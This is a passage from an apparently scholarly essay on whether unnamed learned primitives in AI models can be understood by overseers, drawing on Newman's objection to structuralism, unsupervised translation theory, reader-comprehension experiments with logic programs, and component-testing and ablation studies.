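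The swap is mostly harmless, because both columns divide the patients in the same way. It becomes a problem if somebody retrains the model and copies the old labels, since "on" may now mean "not infected".

Other changes alter how H divides the patients. With two symptoms, H could be on for half the patients instead of 30 percent. Fever would then have probability 0.61 when H is on and 0.01 when it is off, and cough would have 0.595 and 0.105. All four combinations of symptoms would still have the same probabilities as before. Adding a third symptom that depends on H generally rules out such changes and leaves only the swap, provided H accounts for all the links between symptoms. More observations can therefore settle the numbers attached to H, but they can't show whether H is an infection or a nurse's habit.

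### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Russell argued that all we know about the world outside our perceptions is its structure. Two systems have the same structure if we can pair their members one to one so that related members of one correspond to related members of the other. For example, a group of people has the same structure as a map with a dot for each person and a line between any two who know each other.

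The mathematician Max Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, objected that this makes our knowledge nearly empty. If we know only structure, we can claim only that some relation R gives the world a certain structure W. Suppose W is a ring of four, and let R hold from a cup to a key, from the key to a lamp, from the lamp to the Moon and from the Moon to the cup. These four things now form a ring, and any other four could be made to form one in the same way. We can do this for any structure if we have the right number of things, so we learn from the claim only how many things there are.

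Newman shows that it doesn't help to exclude relations like R that are just lists of pairs, which he calls "fictitious". Suppose we already know one structure of the world and have used it to give four events the names a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" then links the first event to each of the other three. This relation is more than a list of pairs, but it is worthless as physics. Russell's defender has to say that physics is about *important* relations. Yet if all we know about a relation is which things it connects, we have no grounds for calling it more important than another that connects the same things.

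The philosopher Rudolf Carnap ran into the same difficulty in a 1928 book. Demopoulos and Friedman explain in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* that he noticed we can shuffle the basic elements of a system, move the relations along with them, and get different relations with the same structure. The hidden-state swap is a small case of this. Carnap proposed to admit only "natural" relations and to treat naturalness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman say it is absurd to regard this as still pure logic, and they are right, because no logical rule distinguishes natural relations from unnatural ones.

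In the printed version of his letter to Newman, Russell wrote that his own claims had been "either false or trivial". Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from that text. Newman's own remedy was to accept that we directly know at least one relation between unperceived events, which he called causal proximity. He warned that a critic could then ask why we shouldn't know other things directly too.

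A similar construction works for the hidden node. In the original column of the table, the probability that H is on is 0.168/0.182, or about 0.92, for a patient with both symptoms, 0.56 for fever alone, 0.25 for cough alone and 0.03 for neither. A computer could use these probabilities to label each patient "on" or "off" at random. The labels would have exactly the statistical links to fever and cough that H has in the model, even though the computer generated them after the nurse wrote down the symptoms. A perfect fit to the data therefore can't show that H stands for anything in the patients.

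One answer is that an arrow from H to fever means that H *causes* fever, which the lottery does not. This is a good answer, and it follows Newman's remedy, because the reader supplies a relation already familiar from elsewhere, causation. It also suggests an experiment. If H is an infection, treating it should reduce the symptoms, but changing the lottery results would not.

### Links to observed quantities

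Wentworth's relabeled sprinkler network has no names at all, but most models keep the names of their observed variables. Philosophers write such partly named theories as Ramsey sentences, after Frank Ramsey. If a theory Θ uses observational terms O₁, …, Oₙ and theoretical terms T₁, …, Tₘ, its Ramsey sentence replaces each theoretical term with a variable:

$$\exists \tau_1 \ldots \exists \tau_m\; \Theta(O_1,\ldots,O_n;\ \tau_1,\ldots,\tau_m)$$

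For the clinic, this amounts to claiming that *some* two-state quantity has the listed relations to fever and cough. In his letter, Russell relied on a link of this type. He wrote that he had always assumed the events we don't perceive are continuous in space and time with those we do.

Demopoulos and Friedman think that links to observation can settle which things a theory is about, but not which of the many relations among those things its theoretical terms refer to. If the theory is consistent, its observable consequences are true, and the world contains the right number of things, then its Ramsey sentence is true as well. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that this kind of structuralism is a form of anti-realism about science, although it is usually called structural *realism*. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used much the same argument against a wider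 range of realist views.

Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that the charge of triviality doesn't show that structural claims are uninformative, and that structure may be the most we can hope to know. He has a point about H, because the full clinic model implies that four symptoms occur together in a particular pattern, and the records could refute this. But this information is about the symptoms, so an overseer who wants to know what H is needs more.

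Observed links eliminate many candidates. If eye color has nothing to do with fever, H can't be eye color. But the links can't distinguish an infection from a nurse's habit until somebody records a variable on which the two differ, such as a laboratory result or which nurse was on duty. For inv, the links to "mother" and "father" fully determine the meaning.

### How many axioms it takes

In 1978 the AI researcher Patrick Hayes proposed writing down everyday knowledge of physics as a large set of logical axioms. He wanted many facts for each concept because he thought a sparse set of axioms would leave the meanings of its symbols too open. The sprinkler network has this problem, since its five arrows also fit a story about sleep. If the model also implied that t9b usually ends within hours of sunrise and never occurs under a roof, t9b could hardly be sleep quality.

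In an idealized case, each new axiom is false under half of the remaining wrong readings. Fourteen axioms would then reduce 10,000 wrong readings to fewer than one on average (10,000/2¹⁴ ≈ 0.6). Real axioms eliminate fewer readings, because many follow from others and so rule out nothing new.

However, even a dense set of axioms doesn't answer Newman's objection, because every axiom stays true if we shuffle the unobserved elements and move the relations along with them. More axioms narrow the choice only among relations that a reader already takes seriously, such as weather and sleep. Since human readers choose among such relations, Hayes's idea can help them in practice.

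A hidden node with links to twenty observed variables should be easier to identify than one with links to four. More links can't make the reference of inv any more definite, but a reader who also finds inv in rules for siblings and ancestors has more chances to recognize it as "parent". But dependency tracing works best when most possible links are missing, and compression favors models with few links. A system that is easy to trace may therefore give few clues about what its latent primitives mean. The committee that Hayes wanted for his project never met, so nobody has tried dense connections on the scale he had in mind.

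### Translation without parallel texts

The most precise case for getting meaning from structure comes from research on whales. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, ask whether anyone could translate animal communication without a single example of a message paired with its translation. They start with a set of candidate translators and a prior, ρ, which measures how plausible a text is in English. Given m messages x₁, …, xₘ, the method chooses the translator f whose outputs are most plausible overall:

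$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{1}{\rho(f(x_i))}$$

They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences about which animal eats which. The verb comes first, then the eater, then the eaten: *bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd siarc eog* and *bwytaodd eog bennog*. The reader knows in English that sharks eat sharks, sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, and herring eat small crustaceans called mysids. There are 24 ways to match the three Welsh animals with different English ones, and only one makes all three sentences true. *Siarc* must be the shark, since it is the only animal in these facts that eats its own kind, so *eog* is salmon and *bennog* is herring. Without the first sentence, the three words could also mean salmon, herring and mysids.

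Goldwasser and colleagues generalize this to random networks of facts. The unknown language has r concepts and English has n, with d facts per concept on average. The parameter α measures how far the two networks agree, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they agree on every fact about the shared concepts. With at least 99 percent probability, the share of mistranslated messages is at most of the order of

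$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha^2 d} + \frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{r \log n}{m}}$$

Collecting more messages shrinks the second term but not the first. The first falls only if the networks agree more or contain more facts per concept, and if α halves, d must quadruple to compensate. Here d is Hayes's density, and the formula quantifies its effect.

They tested the formula on artificial languages with up to nine concepts, which they matched to ten in the target language. Translation became more accurate as the unknown language gained concepts. The full theorem guarantees nothing at this size, because an error rate can't exceed 1 and the theorem's bound, with its constants included, is more than 100 even when the networks agree almost perfectly. The simulations are therefore the only evidence for small systems.

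A second model assumes no grammar or network in the unknown language. It relies on shared nonsense, meaning texts such as "I died 3 times tomorrow" that are implausible in both languages. A wrong translator will eventually produce such texts. For example, one that turned "reef" into "ocean basin" would soon produce text about sea turtles living in the deep ocean. In this model, the method works if describing the translator takes few bits compared with the number of different texts in the language.

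Both models assume the reader starts with a lot. The correct translator has to be among the candidates, and the prior has to reflect enough of what the speakers know. The proofs also ignore the computing time needed to find the best translator, which could be enormous. In the network model, every unknown concept has a counterpart in English, and the method assumes that links in the two networks stand for the same relation. It has to work out which animal is which, but not that the links are about eating. The theorem is therefore compatible with Newman's objection. Structure is enough here because the reader already understands one of the networks and the relation in it.

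H might be identifiable in this way if it is an infection and has enough links. But a primitive that matches no human concept has no correct translation. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and the language of sperm whales. When translating a conversation about the whales' sonar sense, she might have nothing better to write than "(something about echolocation)". They add that a better description may be possible, since some people blind from birth understand verbs of seeing as accurately as sighted people do.

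A translation can sound plausible and still be wrong. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two beings who talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation natural. An overseer could likewise find the explanations of an AI's private concepts sensible without noticing that they are wrong.

### What remains of the three views

The claim that an unlabeled primitive is as opaque as a neuron is strongest for latent primitives with few links to anything observed. It is false for inv, because the definition fixes what inv refers to, whatever it is called. It is partly true in deep libraries, where a primitive has a definition but nobody can read it in full.

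Defenders of explicit structure can claim that defined primitives are readable in more than syntax, because a definition in known terms also determines what a symbol refers to. For latent primitives, they can claim only that structure narrows the plausible readings, and only for someone who already understands the observed variables and, ideally, what the arrows mean. Translation without parallel texts gives those who expect names to be found later a reason for confidence when people already have the concept and the model contains enough information about it. If people have no matching concept, someone has to teach it to them, and the theory can't predict whether they will learn it.

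## How well people reason with unnamed definitions

Few researchers have run experiments on how much unnamed definitions help readers. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the two most relevant ones, in which students answered questions about short logic programs. Schmid, Zeller and colleagues had published the first of these a year earlier in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, which includes some results that the later paper omits.

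### A reading test for programs

The phrase "ultra-strong" comes from the AI researcher Donald Michie, who in 1988 proposed three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. To meet the strong standard, it must also state what it has learned in symbols. The ultra-strong standard requires that people who study those symbols do better at the task than people who study only the data. Any system that writes logic programs meets the strong standard. Wentworth in effect complains that this isn't enough to meet the ultra-strong one.

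Muggleton and colleagues modeled their test on school reading exercises, in which children read a passage and answer questions about it. They define a program's comprehensibility, for a given group of people, as the average accuracy with which those people can apply it to new cases after studying it briefly. Their definition requires people to do this without seeing the program, but in the first experiment the screen showed it again alongside the first question, so the experiment tested rule-following more than memory. This makes it relevant to the dispute, because an overseer can also keep the program open.

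They also call a symbol public for a group if everyone in the group already knows it, and private otherwise. "Phenanthrene" is public among chemists and private for most other people.

### Family relations with the names removed

Eighty-seven cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück began the first experiment in April 2016. All had passed at least one course in Prolog, a logic programming language. They saw a family tree of 17 people, along with four programs shown one at a time, each defining a relation called p. The relations were grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor.

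Some students saw the words "mother" and "father" and ordinary first names. Others saw the same relations labeled q1 and q2, with two-letter codes for the people. This second version is very close to Wentworth's relabeled diagram. Each student answered seven questions per program, five about whether p held for a given pair and two about whom it held for. The students also had to suggest a meaningful name for p, either before or after the seven questions.

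Three students didn't finish, and the researchers excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, which left 78. If those six had mostly seen private symbols, excluding them makes the symbols look easier to reason with than they were.

Students with public names scored higher on all four programs. The difference was statistically significant only for grandfather, where Schmid and colleagues estimate it at 1.55 points out of 7 (p = 0.03, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3 percent of the time). For great-grandparent, the estimate was 1.12 points (p = 0.069).

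Students with private symbols could still reason with the definitions. The average score on great-grandparent, across both versions, was 6.2. If the two groups were about equal in size, the students with private symbols averaged at least about 5.5, even if everyone with public names scored perfectly. Guessing would earn about 3, assuming the same answer format as in the published grandparent questions.

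Experienced readers may need the names even less. In a pilot with 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, and most worked out what the programs meant from either version. Schmid and colleagues concluded that this group gained nothing from public names, but the 13 students with perfect scores had no room to improve.

These results show that ordinary students can calculate with meaningless strings, at least for programs of two to eight rules. This is consistent with Wentworth, who never denied that people can do so.

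### Readers who found the right name

Students who worked out what p meant did much better than those who didn't. The table gives their average scores out of 7, with the number of students in brackets.

| Program | Correct name | Incorrect name | No name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6.68 (28) | 5.15 (46) | 4.75 (4) |
| Grandparent | 6.56 (50) | 5.04 (23) | 3.40 (5) |
| Great-grandparent | 6.76 (54) | 5.78 (18) | 3.00 (6) |
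| Ancestor | 5.75 (32) | 3.08 (39) | 2.86 (7) |

The gap between students who gave correct names and those who gave incorrect ones is significant for every program (p < 0.001). On the first three programs, students with a wrong name still answered most questions correctly. Many of their names were close to correct, such as "grandfather" for the grandparent relation, and students could always reread the rules.

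Ancestor, the only recursive program of the four, was the exception. Students who misnamed it, often with something vague like "related", did about as well as someone guessing. So even a definition of four rules can be too hard for many readers if they have to follow it through several repetitions. Ancestor also always came last, and Schmid and colleagues suggest that tiredness or boredom may have contributed to the poor results.

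Finding the name may have made the questions easier. Muggleton and colleagues point out that being able to answer the questions may instead have helped people recognize the relation. Skill at logic could also explain both.

Students who had to name p before answering questions generally didn't score higher than those who answered first. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a meaning to spare readers some of the work of running the program in their heads. The result doesn't settle whether thinking of a name helps people reason, because people may look for names without being told to. About a third of the Imperial students made notes on their papers, and some of these notes showed that they had named the predicates before answering.

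Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, read the same data more skeptically. They note that students with public names did not answer consistently faster, so the experiment did not confirm what they consider a natural assumption, that intermediate concepts must mean something to a reader. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that public names make programs easier to understand, but they base this on scores rather than answer times, so the two readings are compatible. The data support a modest gain in accuracy, clear for one program in four, but not a reliable gain in speed.

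The predicate p kept its placeholder name in both versions, and so did p1, the invented predicate in some of the programs, although Fürnkranz and colleagues say that all predicates in the public version had meaningful names. The experiment therefore compared a familiar base vocabulary with an unfamiliar one. It didn't measure how much students would have gained from seeing p1 labeled "parent", which is the help a language model would offer by supplying names.

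### What an invented predicate adds for a reader

Each student saw two of the four programs with p1 and two without it. In all four programs, p1 covered mothers and fathers, as inv did in the earlier grandparent program. It shortens some programs much more than others.

| Program | Without p1 | With p1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 rules, 6 literals | 3 rules, 7 literals |
| Grandparent | 4 rules, 12 literals | 3 rules, 7 literals |
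| Great-grandparent | 8 rules, 32 literals | 3 rules, 8 literals |
| Ancestor | 4 rules, 10 literals | 4 rules, 9 literals |

If shorter programs are easier to read, p1 should help most with great-grandparent, where it removes three quarters of the text. Muggleton and colleagues found an improvement of about 1.6 points there, but only for students who had private symbols and named p after answering the questions, and the result was marginal (p = 0.09). p1 helped with some programs but not others, and students with private symbols did best on ancestor when p1 was absent.

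An effect of 1.6 points out of 7 would matter if it were real. But the design had eight versions, so each comparison of this kind was between roughly ten students and ten others, too few to detect anything but a large difference. Nobody knows yet whether invented predicates help readers, and researchers who say that compressing a program makes it more readable are still relying on intuition.

Fürnkranz and colleagues share that intuition. Their example is a rule that tests whether an even or odd number of switches are on. For five switches, a flat version needs 16 rules, one for each combination that passes the test, while a layered version with three invented predicates needs eight. For ten switches, the numbers are 512 and 18. They argue that the layered version must be easier to understand, and it is hard to disagree when the difference is that large. But they know of no psychological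 research that supports the claim in general, and they suspect that it holds only if the intermediate concepts mean something to the reader.

Some evidence conflicts with this. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) tests new terms in machine explanations. One version of the explanation defines and names a combination of conditions at the top and then uses the name, while the other writes out the combination wherever it is needed. The paper's hypothesis was that people would use the named version faster, although it also notes that they have to take in an additional idea.

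An earlier paper from the same line of research, *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), found the opposite. People took longer when the explanation named the new terms, and they were less satisfied with it. In the paper's statistical model, naming the terms added about as much time as three or four more lines of text. There were also possible signs that accuracy rose with the number of new concepts, so the slower reading may have had some benefit.

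This seems to come from the effort of looking things up. A reader who meets a new term has to find its definition, remember it and return to the original line. Every new reader has to make this effort, while the term saves more effort each time it is used again. Invented primitives are therefore worst suited to a short explanation that someone reads once. They should work much better in a large library that an overseer studies for months, because the overseer has time to learn the terms, but these experiments didn't test that.

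The arrangement of rules can matter even when every word is familiar. Muggleton and colleagues cite research by Lakkaraju and others (2016), which compared a set of independent rules with a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. People answered questions about the independent rules faster and more accurately, and their written descriptions of the resulting classes were three times as accurate. Readers can understand an independent rule on its own, but to understand a rule in the list they have to remember everything that earlier rules have excluded.

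### An invented chemistry

The second experiment comes closest to testing whether people do better with the definition of an unfamiliar concept than without it, as the strong claim requires. In December 2016, 43 students at Osnabrück read a scenario in which they worked in a laboratory with substances called aa, ab and so on. Two reactions, q1 and q2, turned some substances into others. The students also saw a short list of pairs of substances, showing which were "exothermic" and which were not. A pair was exothermic if a reaction or chain of reactions leading from the first substance to the second gave off energy.

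The learning system Metagol had produced four rules from these examples:

```
exothermic(X,Y) if q1(X,Z) and q1(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q1(X,Z) and q2(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q2(X,Z) and q2(Z,Y)
exothermic(X,Y) if q2(X,Z) and q1(Z,Y)
```

The researchers randomly divided the students into two groups. The 22 in the first group had to work out the rules from the examples and answer seven questions. They then saw Metagol's rules and answered seven similar questions. The 21 in the second group did an unrelated task, then saw the rules without having to work them out first.

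Only one student in the first group found the correct rules. Thirteen tried to write something down, and most of their attempts were too narrow or too broad. One student, for example, wrote only the last of the four rules. The table leaves out the successful student, who got full marks on both tests.

| Group | Score without the rules | Score with the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rules first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
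| Saw the rules immediately (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

The first group's improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). It somewhat overstates the benefit of the rules, though, because by the second test these students had already spent time with the material and answered similar questions. A cleaner comparison, between their first score and the second group's only score, gives a difference of about 2.6 points, which is still more than one standard deviation.

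A student who guessed every answer would average about 3, so the starting score of 1.76 probably means that many students chose "don't know". The rules gave students answers where they had none before, but did not raise the second group's average far above guessing. Scores in that group varied widely (standard deviation 2.39), so some students must have had trouble even with four rules in front of them.

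Even so, this is strong evidence that structure helps. Everyone had the same observations and the same private symbols, and the first group improved when the researchers added the definition, without any translation of q1 or q2. The name "exothermic" can't explain the gain, since the students already had it, and in real chemistry the word has nothing to do with the number of reactions in a chain. The strong claim fails on the narrow question of whether a definition in unfamiliar terms tells a reader anything useful.

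It is unclear how far this carries over to a machine's private concepts. The task involved four short rules that fit on one screen, while the systems that worry Byrnes would contain millions of entries. The concept was also familiar, although Muggleton and colleagues describe the second experiment, in a manuscript version of the paper, as a test of predicates that are novel to the reader. The researchers built the chemistry by copying the family tree from the first experiment and relabeling mother and father, so "exothermic" was a new name for the same "two steps away" relation as "grandparent".

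The rules also use no invented predicates as building blocks. The students read a learned concept defined directly in the base vocabulary, which is the easiest kind of defined primitive. A deep library would require them to understand one unnamed concept in terms of another.

Finally, the students could answer the questions by matching symbols, without knowing any chemistry. To decide whether ac and an form an exothermic pair, they could find q2(ac,ag) and q1(ag,an) in the list of observations and see that these match the fourth rule. Wentworth would rightly say that the students had learned to use the definition without learning what it stood for.

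The comparison group was also at a disadvantage, because they saw a fixed list of examples and couldn't choose further pairs to test, as an engineer can when reverse-engineering a chip. The experiment therefore compares having a definition with having a few examples. Someone who could run tests on a neuron might do better than the students who saw only the examples.

### When learned rules do harm

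Explicit rules can also leave people worse off than no rules. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a board game with and without rules that a machine had learned. They also describe earlier work suggesting that familiar terms are not enough. Early programs learned to classify chess endgames from carefully chosen features of the board, but their decision trees were so complex that chess experts struggled to understand them.

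Their first three trials used tic-tac-toe and showed no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played it well. They then disguised the game as the "Island Game", in which a player wins by holding all three territories on an island or three copies of the same resource. Few people notice that the winning combinations match the lines in tic-tac-toe.

A learning system called MIPlain produced rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. Its base vocabulary included the pair, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third place is empty. The rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none, because your opponent can then block only one of the pairs.

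The rule for winning in three moves is to make exactly one pair, let the opponent block it, and then be in a position to win in two moves. MIPlain spread this over five rules with four invented predicates, because its templates allowed only two conditions per rule. The players did not see these predicates. The researchers translated the rules into text and pictures and left out the repetition.

Of 90 people recruited online, the researchers analyzed 58 whose initial performance was neither very good nor very poor. They randomly split these participants into two groups of 29. Both groups practiced on nine choices and saw the correct answers, but only one group received explanations based on the rules. Participants then chose moves in 15 test positions.

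| Winnable in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
| Two moves | Better choices (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse choices (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". In their account, a rule is useful only if applying it takes less mental work than solving the problem directly. Winning in one move is already easy, so a rule saves no effort. They also propose that a rule does harm if people would have to search too large a space of possible rules to learn it. They write the limit as

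$$B = m^n\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of predicates in the vocabulary, j the maximum number of conditions in a rule, and n the number of rules that everyone in the group can grasp. With their values (m = 4, p = 2, j = 2), each additional rule multiplies the space by 32. Two rules give about a thousand possibilities, four give about a million and seven give 34 billion. They estimate that the online group could handle two rules and a student group four, whereas the strategy for winning in three moves takes seven once unfolded.

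The numbers are less exact than they look. Ai and colleagues estimated the limits from how much of the strategy people could describe in the same experiment, so the results don't test those limits independently. Positions that take three moves also differ from the others in more than the length of the rule. A follow-up, *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), still presents both parts of the window as conjectures.

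The harm deserves attention, even though it comes from one sample. Ai and colleagues suggest that people half understood the strategy, abandoned their own judgment and applied a fragment of the rule. An overseer who partly understands a definition could make the same mistake. The rule was correct and in plain language, and its only unfamiliar concept was "pair", which the researchers had taught beforehand.

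Some players were also asked to describe their strategies. Among the students given explanations, 9 of 23 answers about winning in two moves were of high quality. Nobody in any group gave a high-quality answer about winning in three moves, even though the students given explanations had chosen the right move in 74 percent of the positions they described. People can evidently use a strategy they can't put into words. That may be enough to play a game, but an overseer has to give reasons to other people.

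### Applying a rule and judging it

These experiments all test whether people can apply a definition. The students worked out which pairs satisfied it, and the players picked moves. An overseer also has to decide whether a definition is acceptable, which is a different skill.

Fürnkranz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days of the month and falls on even-numbered ones. Anyone can apply this rule without error, so it is perfectly comprehensible by the accuracy measure, but people reject it because of what they know about weather. If the rule were instead that t9b rises when k2x is odd, they could apply it just as well but would have no reason to object.

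The chemistry experiment has the same problem. Metagol's rules imply that two substances form an exothermic pair whenever exactly two reactions lead from one to the other. Whether a reaction gives off heat doesn't depend on the number of steps, so no chemist would believe this. But a student could score 7 out of 7 without noticing anything wrong. The researchers never asked whether the rules made sense, which was reasonable for their purpose, but that question matters most to an overseer.

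Fürnkranz and colleagues studied how people judge rules written in ordinary words. They collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people, who had to say which of two rules was more plausible. The two rules in each pair fitted the data about equally well. The rules covered subjects such as movie ratings, traffic accidents and the quality of life in cities. The researchers chose these subjects so that participants would understand the rules but couldn't reliably tell whether they were true.

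People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the four topics they preferred longer ones. This counts against the idea that compression produces explanations people will accept. Whether a rule contained conditions that seemed relevant predicted their choices better than its length did. For the rules about cities, the correlation between relevance and preference was about 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1.

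They also cite an earlier study in which people trusted rules more when the conditions belonged together. Readers accepted the claim that a city offers a good quality of life if it has been a European Capital of Culture and is home to many book publishers, but found it less plausible when the second condition was that many airlines had been founded there. In another set of rules, about unemployment in France, coherent and incoherent combinations divided the country in nearly the same way, into mainland and overseas departments. So coherence can make a rule more convincing without making it more accurate.

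Names thus help readers judge a rule by letting them use what they know about the world, which is how someone spots the problem with the weather rule. But names also encourage readers to trust a rule because it sounds right. Private symbols remove both effects, so a reader of Metagol's rules would have no plausible or absurd meaning to judge them by.

Researchers could test judgment directly by giving overseers a faulty definition, such as the hospital's visiting rule with a condition missing so that it excludes adoptive parents, and recording who finds the fault. Some overseers would see public names, others private ones, and a third group only examples of the rule's decisions. If people with private symbols found the fault more often than those with only the examples, structure would have helped them judge a rule, not only follow it. They would still need to know the hospital's policy in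 terms of those symbols to have something to compare the rule with.

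## What testing a component in isolation shows

The students in the chemistry experiment had to work from a fixed list of examples. An overseer with a running system can choose the examples, by taking out one component, feeding it inputs and inspecting the outputs. The method works on an invented predicate and on a neuron, so explicit structure is not a precondition. A full test has five steps:

1. Choose inputs that the component may meet in use, including extreme and unusual ones.
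2. Run the component on them, apart from the rest of the system.
3. Compare each output with the answer a correct component would give.
4. Put the component back, then disable it or swap in a replacement, and run the whole system.
5. Compare the system's behavior with and without the change.

The third step causes most of the trouble because it needs an expected answer. Suppose an unnamed function takes a year and returns 1 for 2024 and 0 for 1900. A tester who guesses that it means "divisible by four" will report the 0 as a bug, while one who guesses "leap year" will accept it, since 1900 was not a leap year.

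Software testers call a source of expected answers a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one the oracle problem. According to *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), the right answers for most real programs take a lot of effort to work out by hand. This is true even when everyone knows what the program is for. An overseer testing an unnamed primitive may not know what would count as a right answer.

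### An hour function with three readings

Suppose the control system of an office building contains a learned function, f8, that takes the hour (0 to 23) and returns 1 or 0. There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 such functions. Testing f8 on one hour rules out half of those that remain, so testing all 24 hours leaves only one, which returns 1 from 7 to 18 and 0 otherwise.

This is as complete as testing gets, but the tester needs the definition to know that. The definition shows that the hour is f8's only input, whereas someone who could only run f8 couldn't rule out that it also checks the date and behaves differently on Sundays.

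The tester still doesn't know whether f8 stands for daylight, working hours or the period when staff may enter. Suppose a rule in the system calls a guard if the side door opens while f8 is 0. At 7 a.m. on a Sunday in late December, when it is still dark in London, f8 returns 1.

| If f8 stands for | Correct output at that moment | Judgment of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0 | Odd, because darkness says little about who may enter |
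| Working hours | 0 | Sensible on weekdays, but misses weekend intruders |
| The access window | 1, if the policy covers every day | Right, if the policy is still in force |

All 24 outputs are the same under each reading, but which of them count as mistakes depends on the reading. If f8 represents daylight in London in late December, it is wrong at four hours (7, 16, 17 and 18), but if it represents an access policy, it may be right at all four.

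More testing can't help, because there are no inputs left to try. The overseer has to look outside the function, for instance at the data it came from. If the system learned f8 from badge swipes at the door, f8 is unlikely to mean daylight. Dependency tracing can also help, since a function that only controls the outside lamps probably has something to do with daylight.

### Checks that need no complete answer

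Testers have several ways to find faults without knowing the right output for every input. They can assert a condition that every output must meet, or run two programs that should agree and investigate any difference. They can also compare two runs of the same program, a method called metamorphic testing. For example, adding 400 to the year should never change the leap-year function's output, so a tester can compare its outputs for 3127 and 3527 without working out whether either is a leap year.

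The table applies such checks to f8, with what the tester has to know for each.

| Check | Applied to f8 | Knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | The output is always 0 or 1 | What type of output other components accept |
| Freedom from crashes | The function also handles 24, −1 and a missing value | Which inputs can occur |
| Symmetry | Hours h and h + 24 give the same output | That the input is a time of day |
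| Agreement between versions | Retraining leaves all 24 outputs unchanged | None, but a difference doesn't show which version is right |

Of the four checks, the symmetry check is the most informative about what f8 should do, but it already requires some knowledge of what the input represents. A tester who thought the input was a temperature would have no reason to expect the same output at 3 and 27. *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of the 1998 technical report that introduced the method, acknowledges that it generally requires knowledge of the problem domain. *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models* (2021) makes the same point about ocean models. Predicting how two outputs relate is often easier than predicting either one, but finding such relations takes experienced experts, and passing the tests doesn't prove the program correct.

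*Intramorphic Testing* (2022) describes a method that complements the others when the tester can edit the code. The tester changes a component and predicts how the whole system's output should change. For example, reversing the comparison inside a sorting program should reverse the order of the sorted list. This is a version of steps four and five with an expected answer, but the tester can predict that answer only by knowing that the component compares things.

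### Disabling transistors one at a time

The best-known attempt to learn what parts do by disabling them used a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) asked whether the methods neuroscientists use on brains would explain a machine that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed its 3,510 main transistors and their connections accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games.

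Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

| Result of forcing one transistor on | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games started | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors. If damage to one brain area abolished one behavior, a neuroscientist might say that the area is responsible for that behavior. By the same reasoning, some of the 186 transistors would be responsible for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, and a different set of games would probably have produced a different list.

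Their other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although those transistors have no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of influence between regions correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Brown (2014) had anticipated the problem in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, with a story about a researcher who studies a hundred computers that have been hit with a hammer. She finds that the display needs the video card to work, but doesn't learn how the computer works.

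Wentworth's supporters can reasonably cite the chip study. Jonas and Kording had a complete wiring diagram and could record or alter anything, yet their analysis didn't recover the organization that engineering students learn. The study is weaker evidence against isolated testing, because they never tested components in isolation. They went straight to the fourth step, and they only simulated the console starting up, with nobody playing.

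A one-bit adder has three inputs: two digits and a carry from the previous column. If someone cut one out of the chip, eight tests would give its complete truth table, and anyone who knows binary arithmetic would recognize it. Jonas and Kording suggest that a search for adders might succeed if researchers could control the inputs and outputs of a small region. They also think disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip were repeating a single operation at the time.

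### When removing more does less damage

Disabling parts one at a time can mislead even in a tiny system. Fakhar and Hilgetag responded directly to the chip study in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022), which examined a network of 19 neurons that had learned to play Space Invaders moderately well. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

When Fakhar and Hilgetag removed neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections, it made little difference, which suggests that the neuron is unimportant. But when they cut only its link to itself, the score fell further than after any other single cut. When they also cut a link from one of the inputs to neuron 0, play recovered.

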